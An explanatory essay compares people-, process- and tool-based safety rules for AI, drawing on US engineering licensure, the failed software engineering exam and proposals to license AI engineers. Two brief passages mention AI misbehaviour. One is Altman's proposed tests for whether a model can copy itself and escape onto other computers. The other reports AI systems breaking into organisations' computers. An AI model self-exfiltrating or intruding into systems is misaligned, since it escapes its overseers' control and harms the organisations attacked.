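# Regulating AI Developers, Their Process or Their Tools: Which Safety Requirements Change Outcomes

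## Three kinds of safety requirement: people, process and tools

Safety regulation is meant to prevent injury by putting duties on whoever builds, sells or runs something dangerous. Governments have long regulated bridges, drugs, aircraft, trucks and food this way, and in the 2020s they began to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). A safety rule can govern people, process or tools. A personnel requirement allows only people with stated qualifications to do or approve certain work. A process requirement makes an organisation follow, document or publish stated steps when it builds or runs something. A tool requirement names the instrument, programming language, metric or test that the organisation must use.

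Real statutes mix all three kinds of requirement, as the EU AI Act does, so it is hard to tell which one had an effect. A hypothetical case lets us consider each separately.

### One hospital, three rules

Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage model, software that reads the notes and vital signs of each patient arriving in the emergency department and ranks patients by how soon a doctor should see them. The main danger is that it ranks someone with sepsis or a heart attack too low.

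Under a personnel requirement, a licensed clinical-software engineer must approve the triage model before any hospital can switch it on. The engineer needs a degree, four years of supervised practice and a pass in a state exam, and can lose the licence for a careless approval. The engineer decides how to evaluate the model. The requirement's effect depends on whether people who pass the exam can spot a bad model, and whether an engineer on the vendor's payroll feels free to refuse approval.

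A process requirement would instead make the maker list the ways the model could misrank a patient, test for each before release, record the findings, and review hospitals' complaints every quarter. Any employee would be allowed to do this work. It will probably help a conscientious maker find faults it would otherwise have missed, but a cynical maker will complete the paperwork and release the model unchanged.

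A tool requirement could be a test on 5,000 past cases kept by the health ministry. The model would have to place at least 98 of every 100 true emergencies in the top category before anyone could sell it. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, but the test's value depends on the cases. If they come from city hospitals with young patients, a rural hospital with old patients can learn little from a pass. A maker that sees the cases in advance can also tune the model to them.

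The ministry's 5,000 cases are a test that the product must undergo. A tool requirement can also bind the builders, for instance by requiring them to write the software in a programming language that rules out certain memory errors. A compulsory language changes the programmers' daily work, whereas a compulsory test does not affect them until the end. An inspector can also check which language they used without measuring the finished product. A test does not need a pass mark. A law may only require the maker to run the test and publish the score, leaving hospitals to decide how to interpret a score of 91.

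Scholars of regulation usually classify rules differently. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or steps a firm uses while it acts. Performance-based rules apply to its output. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to identify its own hazards and remedies. Their example of management-based rules is food safety, where American meat plants have had to find the points in production where contamination can enter since 1996, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach.

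That scheme has no category for rules about who may do the work. It also groups a checklist specified by the regulator with a machine specified by the regulator, although the first is a process requirement and the second a tool requirement. It does show how wide the process category is, from steps that a regulator spells out to a bare duty to have a plan. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours planning requirements for AI, on the ground that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed designs or uniform tests. It makes an exception for narrow products, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can face the same standard test as any other brake. By that reasoning, a triage model could also face a standard test, but a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to test this way.

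### Rules on results, and liability

A rule on results sets the required outcome but not how to achieve it. For the triage model, it might allow each hospital to miss no more than one in every hundred real emergencies, and let the hospital choose its staff, procedures and software. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet the FCC's limits on its effects on the airwaves, but the FCC did not regulate how the toymaker designed it.

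The line between product tests and performance requirements is blurry, and Coglianese and Lazer would classify a safety test with a pass mark as a performance requirement. In practice, though, testing a product on 5,000 stored cases is different from measuring results in actual patients. The test score is a proxy for those results and can diverge from them.

Liability applies even later, after someone has suffered harm, so it shapes the maker's conduct only through the fear of having to pay. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives this as the main reason people who expect severe harm from AI want something that acts earlier. A court can order compensation for the family of one misranked patient, but it is less clear what it could do about a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant.

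### Registration, certification and licensure

Personnel requirements differ in strength, but everyday language doesn't distinguish the levels clearly. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) classifies them by whether they protect an occupation's title (who may use the name) and its scope (who may do the work).

| | What the person must do | Is the title protected? | Is the work closed to others? |
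|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the state a name, an address and the services offered | No | Yes, until they register |
| Certification | Meet a standard of education or skill, by choice | Yes | No |
| Licensure | Meet the state's standard before starting work | Yes | Yes |

If triage reviewers only had to register, the state would know whom to contact after an accident but not whether they were competent. Certification would test their skill but remain voluntary, so a hospital could choose a certified reviewer or hire someone cheaper. Licensure would remove that choice, because only licensed reviewers could do the work. The three don't quite form a single scale of strictness, because certification adds a test of skill but drops the legal obligation that comes with registration.

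The labels "certified" and "licensed" can be misleading. Federal rules bar nurse aides in American nursing homes from providing certain services without a certificate, so their certification is effectively a licence, as the National Governors Association points out. Doctors commonly hold both a state licence to practise and a private certification in their specialty.

Nebraska's guidance, reproduced in the same document, reserves licensure for work that could do serious harm, is done without close supervision, can be clearly defined in law, and is not mostly in the public domain. Signing off a hospital's triage model might meet those criteria. "Working on AI" would be hard to define clearly, and American engineering boards have tried, with little success, to establish a licensing exam for software engineers.

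### Licences for companies and models

The best-known call for licences in AI concerned frontier models, not individual engineers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines them differently. Developers and outside testers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. A fixed collection of evaluations is called an evaluation suite. Testers use some evaluations to check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw out harmful behaviour.

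At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, first proposed that Congress set up a regulator to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence. He also proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent audits to check compliance. The tests are a tool requirement, and his answer included no requirements for the qualifications of the people who write the code.

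The proposal was vague about what exactly the agency would license. In the hearing it was an "effort"; in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. In Smith's example, a government could require separate licences for running the data centre, training the model and releasing it, so Microsoft would need permission to run the machines and OpenAI would need permission to train on them and to release the result. Conditions of each licence could include staff vetting, security procedures or evaluations. A company licence therefore gives the state the power to refuse permission, but its effect on safety depends on which personnel, process or tool requirements it includes. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) similarly describes licensing as prior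 approval whose renewal can depend on continuing compliance with other rules.

The former FCC chairman thought Altman had "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supported the standards and the agency but objected to the licence. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in his experience they came to protect their holders' businesses more than the public. He also compared freely downloadable AI models to pirate radio, which licensing the big stations does not stop.

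OpenAI's position has shifted several times since. In May 2025, Sam Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation" that would not hold the industry back, with almost no mention of safety, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* In June 2026, he urged lawmakers to pay for government testing of models and to reject compulsory approval before release, according to people familiar with his message cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. By September, the company wanted mandatory national rules that included evaluation gates before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that days later the company endorsed parts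 of a federal bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers.

### Regulating the firm

The clearest proposal for regulating developers at the level of the firm is Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argued that the law should apply to large AI companies themselves rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expected frontier rules to apply to about five to ten firms in the United States.

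Their case is partly that model thresholds age badly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from longer "thinking" when used, and o1-mini, a smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Some dangers also come from the firm as a whole, which can let a spy steal its methods or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI firms with banks, where a lapse in the company's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not change after shipment.

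They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up to stay under the spending threshold, but they think courts and regulators could handle this because so few firms are involved. The second, harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to it.

A spending threshold determines only which firms the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those firms must do, which could range from publishing information to something like nuclear regulation, with security clearances and formal training for operators. That last option would put a personnel requirement inside a law about companies. Two legislators can therefore agree to "regulate the developers" when one means companies with billion-dollar budgets and the other means certifying individual engineers.

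### Four questions and the evidence for them

A safety rule of any kind can reduce harm only if it reaches the right developers, they comply, complying changes how they work, and the new way of working causes less harm.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the law on triage reviewers exempts hospitals that build their own models, and so reaches 60 per cent of hospitals. Of those, 80 per cent obtain the signature, and in a quarter of these cases the engineer makes the vendor change something. Only 12 per cent of hospitals (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12) then run a different model because of the law. Leaving aside any influence on other hospitals, the law can reduce harm only in that 12 per cent, and only if the changes were good ones. A ministry's annual report would most likely give the 80 per cent compliance rate, which makes the law look more effective than it is.

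The last question is the hardest to answer because it requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. If missed emergencies fell from 20 to 15 per thousand patients in the year after the law took effect, some or all of the drop could be due to other changes, such as a mild flu season or a better version of the software. It could also be a return to normal, since legislatures tend to act after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whether they act or not. A rule that makes hospitals log their errors may also raise the recorded number while the true number falls.

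Comparison with an unregulated group improves the estimate. If missed emergencies in a neighbouring province without the law fell from 20 to 16 per thousand over the same period, the law's estimated effect is (15 − 20) − (16 − 20) = −1, or one fewer missed emergency per thousand instead of five. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two provinces would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe directly. Random assignment removes most of that worry. If a lottery decides which hospitals come under the rule first, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including things no one thought to measure. But governments rarely assign laws at random, and a catastrophe that has never occurred has no rate to compare.

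Comparisons between places can still provide evidence against a rule. *The public costs and private benefits of occupational regulation* (Rieley, 2014) reviews a book in which the economist Morris Kleiner compared American states that regulate interior designers with states that do not. Fires, injuries from slippery floors and building collapses were no rarer in the regulated states. But most of those states only certified designers, and states that choose to regulate may differ from the others to begin with, so this is limited evidence against licensure. For electricians and plumbers, Kleiner found little sign that regulation reduced injuries, though licensing did raise electricians' wages. By contrast, in states that required more education of preschool teachers, pupils scored higher in reading and mathematics, while the teachers' pay hardly changed.

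## Engineering licences in the United States and the failed software exam

Engineering is an obvious place to look for how a personnel requirement affects technical work. Every American state licenses engineers, because their mistakes can bring down a bridge or a building. A licensed engineer is called a professional engineer, or PE. Most American engineers never become PEs, and when Texas and several professional societies tried to bring software engineers into the system, almost none joined.

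### From degree to seal

IEEE's *PE Certification* (2025), a guide from a society of electrical and electronics engineers, divides the route to a licence into four steps. The candidate first earns an engineering degree from a programme accredited by ABET, the body that reviews American engineering courses, and around graduation sits the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which IEEE describes as 110 multiple-choice questions in 5 hours and 20 minutes. The candidate then completes about four years of engineering work, which a licensed engineer must verify. The last step is the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam, or PE exam, in one discipline. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a federation of the state boards, runs both exams. It had 30 PE exams in 16 disciplines in August 2025, according to Nogle (2025), in *Engineering Forum*.

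The details vary by state. Under *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, people with a degree in a related science can also qualify, but they need eight years of experience instead of four. Applicants give fingerprints for a criminal record check and name at least three engineers who know their work and character. Licensed engineers must renew their licence every year and keep up their training, though the board cannot require more than 15 hours of it a year.

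A licensed engineer can take responsible charge of a project, which means directing the engineering work and answering for it. Slides published by the North Carolina Department of Transportation describe this as "direct control and supervision" over the work the engineer certifies. CSI (2024), a construction industry body, notes that the duty applies to everything the state defines as engineering practice, including early work that never produces a sealed drawing.

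The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name on it. A Texas engineer must put it on every plan, specification or report issued for a project in the state, and a public official enforcing laws on engineering may accept a plan only if it has a seal. The licence matters in practice mostly because a property developer who wants a permit for an office block has to find an engineer with a seal. That engineer need not have drawn the plans, since the Texas act lets an engineer's subordinates work without licences as long as none of them has responsible charge of design or supervision.

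State boards can suspend or revoke a licence, and they learn about much of the bad work from complaints. In Texas any written grievance counts as a complaint, and the board must prioritise those alleging possible public harm. An NCEES newsletter (December 2024) lists the usual grounds for action in Illinois as substandard work, repeated failures to complete continuing education, and unprofessional conduct. The fines can be small. Texas brought in a stricter penalty system in autumn 1997, and by the following spring the board had fined 22 engineers up to $1,000 each, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *Board Issues Administrative Penalties* (1998). An engineer who failed to send the board a copy of their seal's imprint paid $150.

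Officials also have to trust that the seal is genuine. In 2026 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors warned of a significant rise in reports of fraudulently sealed work on freelance websites such as Fiverr and Upwork, some of it apparently done by unlicensed people outside the United States.

### Wyoming, New London and the first laws

Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) explains that the state's engineers were worried about water speculators who called themselves engineers without the training. Only three more states had passed laws by 1917, according to the Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science*. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, a history by the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that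 40 states had licensing laws by 1937.

Texas joined them that year, after a gas explosion on 18 March killed nearly 300 students and teachers at a school in New London. The school stood in the middle of an oil field. It had been paying about $300 a month for natural gas until officials decided to save money by tapping an oil company's wet-gas line, according to History.com's *Natural gas explosion kills nearly 300 at Texas school* (2009). Gas mixed with air and ignited. The legislature responded by passing a licensing law for engineers and requiring suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *New London School Explosion*.

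The smell is the more direct remedy because it warns anyone in the building of a leak, whoever fitted the pipes. A licensing law could have helped at New London only if the school had used a licensed engineer for its gas supply and the engineer had objected to the scheme. The new licence was also weaker than today's. Texas judged applicants on education and experience and did not require exams until 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The board says the legislature added exams because Texas engineers were having trouble getting licences in other states, and it does not mention any failure that an exam might have prevented.

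Engineers nevertheless tend to credit licensing with a great deal. In the magazine editorial *Does certification mean anything?*, Teschler notes that the United States averaged more than one boiler explosion a day in the late 1800s and that such explosions are now rare. He concludes that registration has "had the desired effect". But boiler codes, inspections and better steel came in over the same decades, and Teschler does not compare states that licensed engineers early with those that did so later. He also wrongly describes the New London explosion, which was caused by leaking natural gas, as a boiler explosion.

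### The industrial exemption

In 1995, 44 per cent of American civil engineers held a licence, compared with 9 per cent of electrical engineers and 8 per cent of industrial engineers. By 2012 the figures were 31, 9 and 9 per cent. Hur and colleagues took the 1995 figures from an NCEES bulletin and the 2012 ones from a household survey, so part of the apparent fall among civil engineers may be due to the change of source, but the gap between civil engineers and the others is too large to explain that way.

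Most of these unlicensed engineers work legally. When states began to license engineers, the main supporters were professional associations, and employers opposed strict rules. Hur and colleagues write that employers would accept licences if they could keep using unregulated people for most tasks. Nearly every state allows this through a clause known as the industrial exemption.

Texas added its exemption for employees of private industry in 1965, at industry's request. The current Texas act does not apply to a company's full-time employees when they research, design, make or service the company's own products. A separate subsection extends "products" to software, firmware, hardware and semiconductors. These employees may put "engineer" on their business cards, provided they do not offer engineering services to the public. But the board can require a seal on particular manufactured products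 if public safety demands it.

Employees of private utilities have a narrower exemption, which they lose if they have the final say over designs that go onto other people's property or out to the public. Licensing exemptions for utility engineers became an issue in Massachusetts after the 2018 Merrimack Valley gas explosions. Federal employees are also exempt.

Some firms have stretched the exemption further than its wording seems to allow. *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014), published by the Texas board, is a request for a formal opinion, made because engineering consultancies in South Texas commonly believed that they needed neither licensed engineers nor seals when the client was an industrial company. The exemption covers a company's own staff and excludes anyone who offers engineering to the public, so on a plain reading an outside consultancy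 does not qualify.

The exemption limits how much licensing can reduce errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 9 per cent of a field's engineers hold licences, errors would otherwise be spread evenly among all engineers, and a licence halves its holder's errors. Total errors then fall by 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent. Even if licensed engineers made no errors, the fall would be only 9 per cent. If 31 per cent held licences, as in civil engineering, halving their errors would reduce the total by 15.5 per cent.

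That understates the effect where seals are in use, because the engineer who seals a plan is also responsible for the work of unlicensed staff. If each licence holder directs three unlicensed colleagues and catches a quarter of their errors, those colleagues make up another 27 per cent of the field, and the total reduction becomes 0.045 + (0.27 × 0.25) = 0.1125, or about 11 per cent. Errors are also spread unevenly. States require seals mainly for buildings, roads and other public works, where a design error is especially likely to hurt someone. But an exempt company may not use seals, so no licensed engineer has to check its unlicensed engineers' work.

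### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a discipline it would license. It then asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help work out what an exam should test. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, with a code of ethics, model curricula and a written body of knowledge.

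The request split the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to the Texas licence. The council worried that the public would take a licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could build reliable software, and it did not think anyone knew enough to give that assurance. The IEEE Computer Society carried on and later helped to develop the exam. There was also resistance in the legislature, where Barrientos proposed a bill in 1999 (*S.B. No. 1353*) to limit the board's power over software engineering.

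The ACM also set up a task force on licensing people who write safety-critical software, meaning software whose errors can injure someone. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002), written by the task force's chairs, reports its findings. After talking to licensing bodies, regulators and software engineers who supported licensing, the members unanimously concluded that the existing PE system would be neither practical nor effective for software.

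Two Rice University professors looked back on the first four years of the Texas licence in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002). They had opposed the licence from the start because they feared that universities would have to reshape their computer science degrees to satisfy accreditors. They wrote that it "had practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licensing, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. This account comes from two sceptics at one university, but the later exam figures fit it well.

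In 2006 Texas began requiring every applicant to take a PE exam. No PE exam existed for software, so the change effectively closed the route the state had opened eight years earlier, as NCEES later explained. A consortium of IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and the Texas board campaigned for a new exam. NCEES would develop one only if ten state boards wrote in support. They did, and NCEES approved the project in 2009. When NSPE's *Software Engineering PE Exam Set to Launch in 2013* (2012) appeared, Texas was still the only American jurisdiction that licensed software engineers.

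Supporters expected that to change quickly. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, predicted that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that probably every state would within a few years. But the ten boards had only supported an exam, without requiring anyone to take it.

NCEES first gave the software exam in April 2013 and then offered it once a year. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates, about 16 a year nationwide, and 19 people registered for the sixth. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The review committee recommended dropping the exam, the board of directors agreed in February 2018, and NCEES gave it for the last time in April 2019.

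### Why so few people took the exam

Knight and Leveson had expected a software licence to fail, partly because software engineering had no agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge to examine. An IEEE committee was trying to write one down, but it had explicitly left out the special techniques that safety-critical systems need. Legal challenges from test-takers had also led NCEES to use only multiple-choice questions, each with one demonstrably correct answer, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test judgement about safety. They added that an exam revised every three years would usually be out of date.

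These are good reasons to doubt that passing the exam would show much about a programmer, but they don't explain as well why so few people took it. The consortium did write an exam, and people who need a licence to earn a living will take a poor exam as readily as a good one.

The prerequisites were a more practical obstacle. Before the software exam, a candidate had to pass the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which at the time of the ACM's inquiry covered chemistry, fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the mechanics of materials. Few computer science students take those subjects. Collins, an engineering dean who sat on IEEE-USA's licensure committee, also called this exam an obstacle when the software exam was being phased out. He advised software engineers who could pass it to take the PE exam in computer engineering instead. That exam covers embedded software, operating systems and computer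 security, and is still a route to a licence.

The main explanation is probably that software engineers had no legal need for a licence. Knight and Leveson wrote that virtually everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software would be exempt, because they work for companies or for the government. Electrical engineers have an established body of knowledge, and the Fundamentals exam had a section designed for them, so they face neither of the other two problems, yet only about 9 per cent of them are licensed. Civil engineers, who must often submit sealed designs to public agencies, are three to five times as likely to hold a licence. If NCEES had fixed the prerequisites but left the exemption alone, the share of software engineers with a licence might also have reached about 9 per cent. That would have saved the exam, but most safety-critical programmers would still have been unlicensed.

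A licence could also have cost its holder money. American courts had consistently refused to let people sue software engineers for malpractice, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson expected licensing to change that, and noted that malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Supporters of licensing could reply that personal liability is useful because it gives engineers a reason to refuse dangerous designs, but it also discourages employees who are exempt from the licensing requirement from getting a licence voluntarily.

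The idea of a responsible individual has outlasted the exam. Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, wants each software project to have one clear owner who can veto decisions that affect safety, a role close to responsible charge. He would add a voluntary accreditation, perhaps run by the ACM, that employers might come to look for when hiring senior engineers. Knight and Leveson were pessimistic about voluntary schemes because the industry had largely ignored earlier certificates for software professionals. However, a company could give project owners a veto immediately, without any certificate.

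Texas's wording would exempt AI company employees who build their employer's own models, so anyone proposing to license AI engineers would have to address this exemption first.

### What studies of other licences have found

Most of the evidence on whether licences prevent harm where they are required comes from other occupations. Economists have looked closely at electricians, for whom Kleiner found higher wages but little sign of fewer injuries. They scored each American state's law from 1992 to 2007 on five requirements: age and education, apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. They then compared the scores with electricians' wages, injuries and deaths. Wages were about 12 per cent higher where there was local licensing, on top of any effect of state rules, and some of the state requirements raised wages by 6 to 8 per cent. They found no systematic effect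 on the rate or severity of injuries, or on deaths.

Electricians' injury rate fell by almost two-thirds over those years while more states adopted licensing. But new federal safety standards, including limits on work with live circuits, came into force between 1993 and 1996, and the largest single drop came in 1996. The study also counted only injuries to electricians, so it would not show whether licensing protected the public, for example by preventing fires in customers' houses.

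A 2015 White House review of the wider literature found that stricter licensing had improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies. *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (Kleiner, 2017) reported that tougher requirements have few and typically small effects on health or quality, even in widely licensed occupations. Workers in occupations that every state licenses earn 8 to 15 per cent more per hour than unlicensed people with similar education and skills. In one of Kleiner's examples, states that restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor's supervision had 10 per cent higher prices for healthy-child check-ups and no difference in child mortality. This example is weak evidence about whether to require training, because it concerns restrictions on people who are already trained.

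The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* gives a longer list, running to 2022. Of its 29 studies, 5 found that licensing improved quality, 12 found no effect, 9 were mixed and 3 found that quality was worse. The institute campaigns against licensing, which is a reason for some caution about how it chose and labelled the studies. A simple tally also gives a small study that could not have detected a benefit the same weight as a large one that could have detected one but did not.

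Few of the 29 studies are about safety, and none is about engineers. Eight concern schoolteachers, and three of the five favourable results concern estate agents. One study uses flight delays to measure pilots' performance, and others use judges' marks for florists or Tripadvisor reviews of tour guides. Only four use death rates. One on nurse practitioners and one on physicians found no effect, another on physicians had mixed results, and the fourth found that early midwifery licensing laws reduced deaths among mothers.

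The midwifery result shows that a licence can save lives and that researchers can detect the effect. Midwives in the early twentieth century were perhaps an unusually favourable case. Many had little formal training, so even a modest standard could change how they worked, and births and mothers' deaths were common enough to compare. Most engineers today, by contrast, have a degree before they consider a licence, and fatal design errors are rare.

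Hur and colleagues studied engineers' wages and hours from 2001 to 2012. They did not measure failures, but their results bear on whether the licence restricts anyone. In their model, a licence that keeps people out of the work raises the pay of those already in it, but pay falls back towards the competitive level when unlicensed engineers can do most of the same jobs. They found only small effects on pay, as one would expect if the industrial exemption leaves most of the work open. However, they warn that their data recorded which engineers the laws covered, not which ones held licences, which makes any effect look smaller.

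### The trouble with counting failures

Structural engineers disagree about whether states should require a separate, harder licence for designing large structures. Opponents ask for evidence of failures that would justify one. STRUCTURE magazine, which is sympathetic to the separate licence, replied that the true cause of a collapse may never come out. When L'Ambiance Plaza collapsed during construction in 1987 and killed 28 workers, legal settlements ended the investigation before anyone had established a definitive cause. Many buildings have also never faced the storm or earthquake they were supposed to be designed for, so a bad design can go unnoticed for decades.

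Fatal design failures are rare, which makes it hard to measure a law's effect on them. If a state averages two a decade and the failures are independent, it will have one or none in about 41 per cent of decades by chance, so a drop from two to one after a new law is very weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers would have to pool many states over many years, and building codes, materials and design software would also change in that time.

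But if failures are too rare and too poorly recorded to show that the present licence is inadequate, they can't show that it works either. Engineering societies have demanded evidence when a stricter rule did not suit them. When NCEES proposed that new licence holders should have a master's degree or 30 extra credits of study, ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, objected that there was "no evidence" it would benefit public health and safety.

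Researchers could count the serious errors that officials find when they check plans, or compare damage to similar buildings after the same earthquake, rather than wait for collapses. They could also compare states with different licensing rules. STRUCTURE magazine listed seven that reserve all or certain structures for licensed structural engineers, while most others accept any PE. Texas licensed people without an exam until 1992 and required one afterwards, so its records should include engineers licensed under each rule who did the same kind of work at the same time.

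## Proposals to license AI engineers and certify AI auditors

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds a commercial AI product. This would include employees of companies such as Meta, most of whom the industrial exemption would excuse from needing an ordinary engineering licence. Sharma wants AI engineering to become a profession like medicine, with a duty to the public that comes before the employer's profits.

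Sharma traces much of the harm from AI to engineers' choices. In 2020 developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose Covid-19, predict its spread or help care for patients, and some took only four weeks to build, test and deploy. One review she cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use. She separates technical mistakes, such as training a house-price model on data from Seattle and using it in Oaxaca, from ethical ones, such as selling hospitals a half-finished product during a pandemic. She expects licences and written standards to work best against technical mistakes, and puts more hope in the culture a profession develops to prevent ethical ones.

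### What the licence would require

A federal board would issue the licences, because AI products easily cross state lines. It would first define who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma would exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors, comparing them to doctors doing laboratory research, who are not practising medicine. She counts training a model as engineering, but leaves the board to decide whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model also counts. The board could later create several grades of licence, as medicine has done by letting nurse practitioners do some work that once only doctors could do.

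Applicants would need to hold a degree from an accredited university and demonstrate their competence. Many universities already teach AI degrees with similar courses, but very few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these subjects compulsory.

Under Sharma's proposal, licensed engineers would have to follow binding standards. She wants these to be as detailed as the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which psychiatrists use to diagnose disorders such as depression. The manual took thousands of experts six years of literature reviews, field tests and public comment. Sharma finds the existing AI guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and the ACM's code of ethics "threadbare" by comparison. She wants experts in each field to write their own standards, since training a model for medical diagnosis takes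 different knowledge from training one for national security.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, for example by failing to check training data for privacy violations. A disciplinary tribunal could then fine the engineer, order retraining, limit the licence to certain work, or revoke it. Sharma acknowledges that medical boards, her main precedent, are short of staff and money and often fail to act on poor care. She would fund the AI board generously, give half its seats to people from outside the practising profession, and perhaps assign enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

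Large teams make it hard to decide whom to discipline. Sharma bases her answer on the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change and assumed that someone else would check it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Under the same principle, which engineers call responsible charge, an AI profession could hold whoever gives final approval to a product responsible for everything from the training data to the red-teaming.

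Injured people could also sue an engineer for malpractice, even if they were never the engineer's customers. Courts would ask whether other experts accept what the engineer did, a test known as customary care. Sharma thinks this test would protect careful engineers from juries that distrust a technology they don't understand.

She overstates how far American engineering has professionalised when she describes all this as a familiar playbook, already in use in "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical". Few electrical engineers hold a licence. Her evidence that licences raise quality comes mainly from the history of medicine. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and licensing laws later helped drive out untrained practitioners. But the same reforms also lengthened medical courses and added bacteriology, so it is hard to say how much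 licensing contributed.

### Refusing an employer

For the largest AI companies, the most important part of the proposal is Sharma's claim that a licence would let engineers refuse orders. A hospital, she writes, cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would make the care negligent. If AI engineers collectively decided that releasing very capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, and prohibited it, Meta could not make its employees release them. Gosier (2026) interviewed Sharma for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* after a summer in which AI systems had broken into several organisations' computers. Sharma said that a profession would let engineers dissent from an order "without having to resign".

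Today, a company can easily replace an engineer who refuses an order with a colleague who will carry it out. Under a compulsory licence, replacing the engineer wouldn't help the company, because every colleague legally able to do the work would risk the same penalty for carrying out the order. A voluntary certificate wouldn't have this effect, because people without one could still legally do the work.

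The protection depends on the strength of the rule behind it, however. Under customary care, a minority opinion is acceptable if it has responsible support, which Sharma considers an advantage while the science is unsettled. It also means that when experts disagree about whether a model is safe to release, the company can give the job to a licensed engineer who thinks it is. Refusal would therefore work best against practices the profession had already clearly banned.

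An oath to "do no harm" might give little protection to an AI engineer who objects to a project. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a physician working for a drug company objected to developing a children's medicine that contained saccharin, and left after the company took her off the project. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against her, partly because the general language of the Hippocratic oath did not forbid the research.

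### What the engineering and computing societies want

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose members include the licence holders described earlier, wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Its proposal covers fewer products than Sharma's plan but more kinds of worker. An engineer who builds a chatbot for choosing shoes would need a licence under her plan but probably not under NSPE's. The hospital manager who runs the triage model might need one under NSPE's, because it also covers people who deploy or oversee systems.

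The phrase "the same standards" leaves open whether the industrial exemption would apply too. If it did, most people at OpenAI or Google could keep working without a licence. NSPE also has an interest in the result, since its members already hold the qualification others would need.

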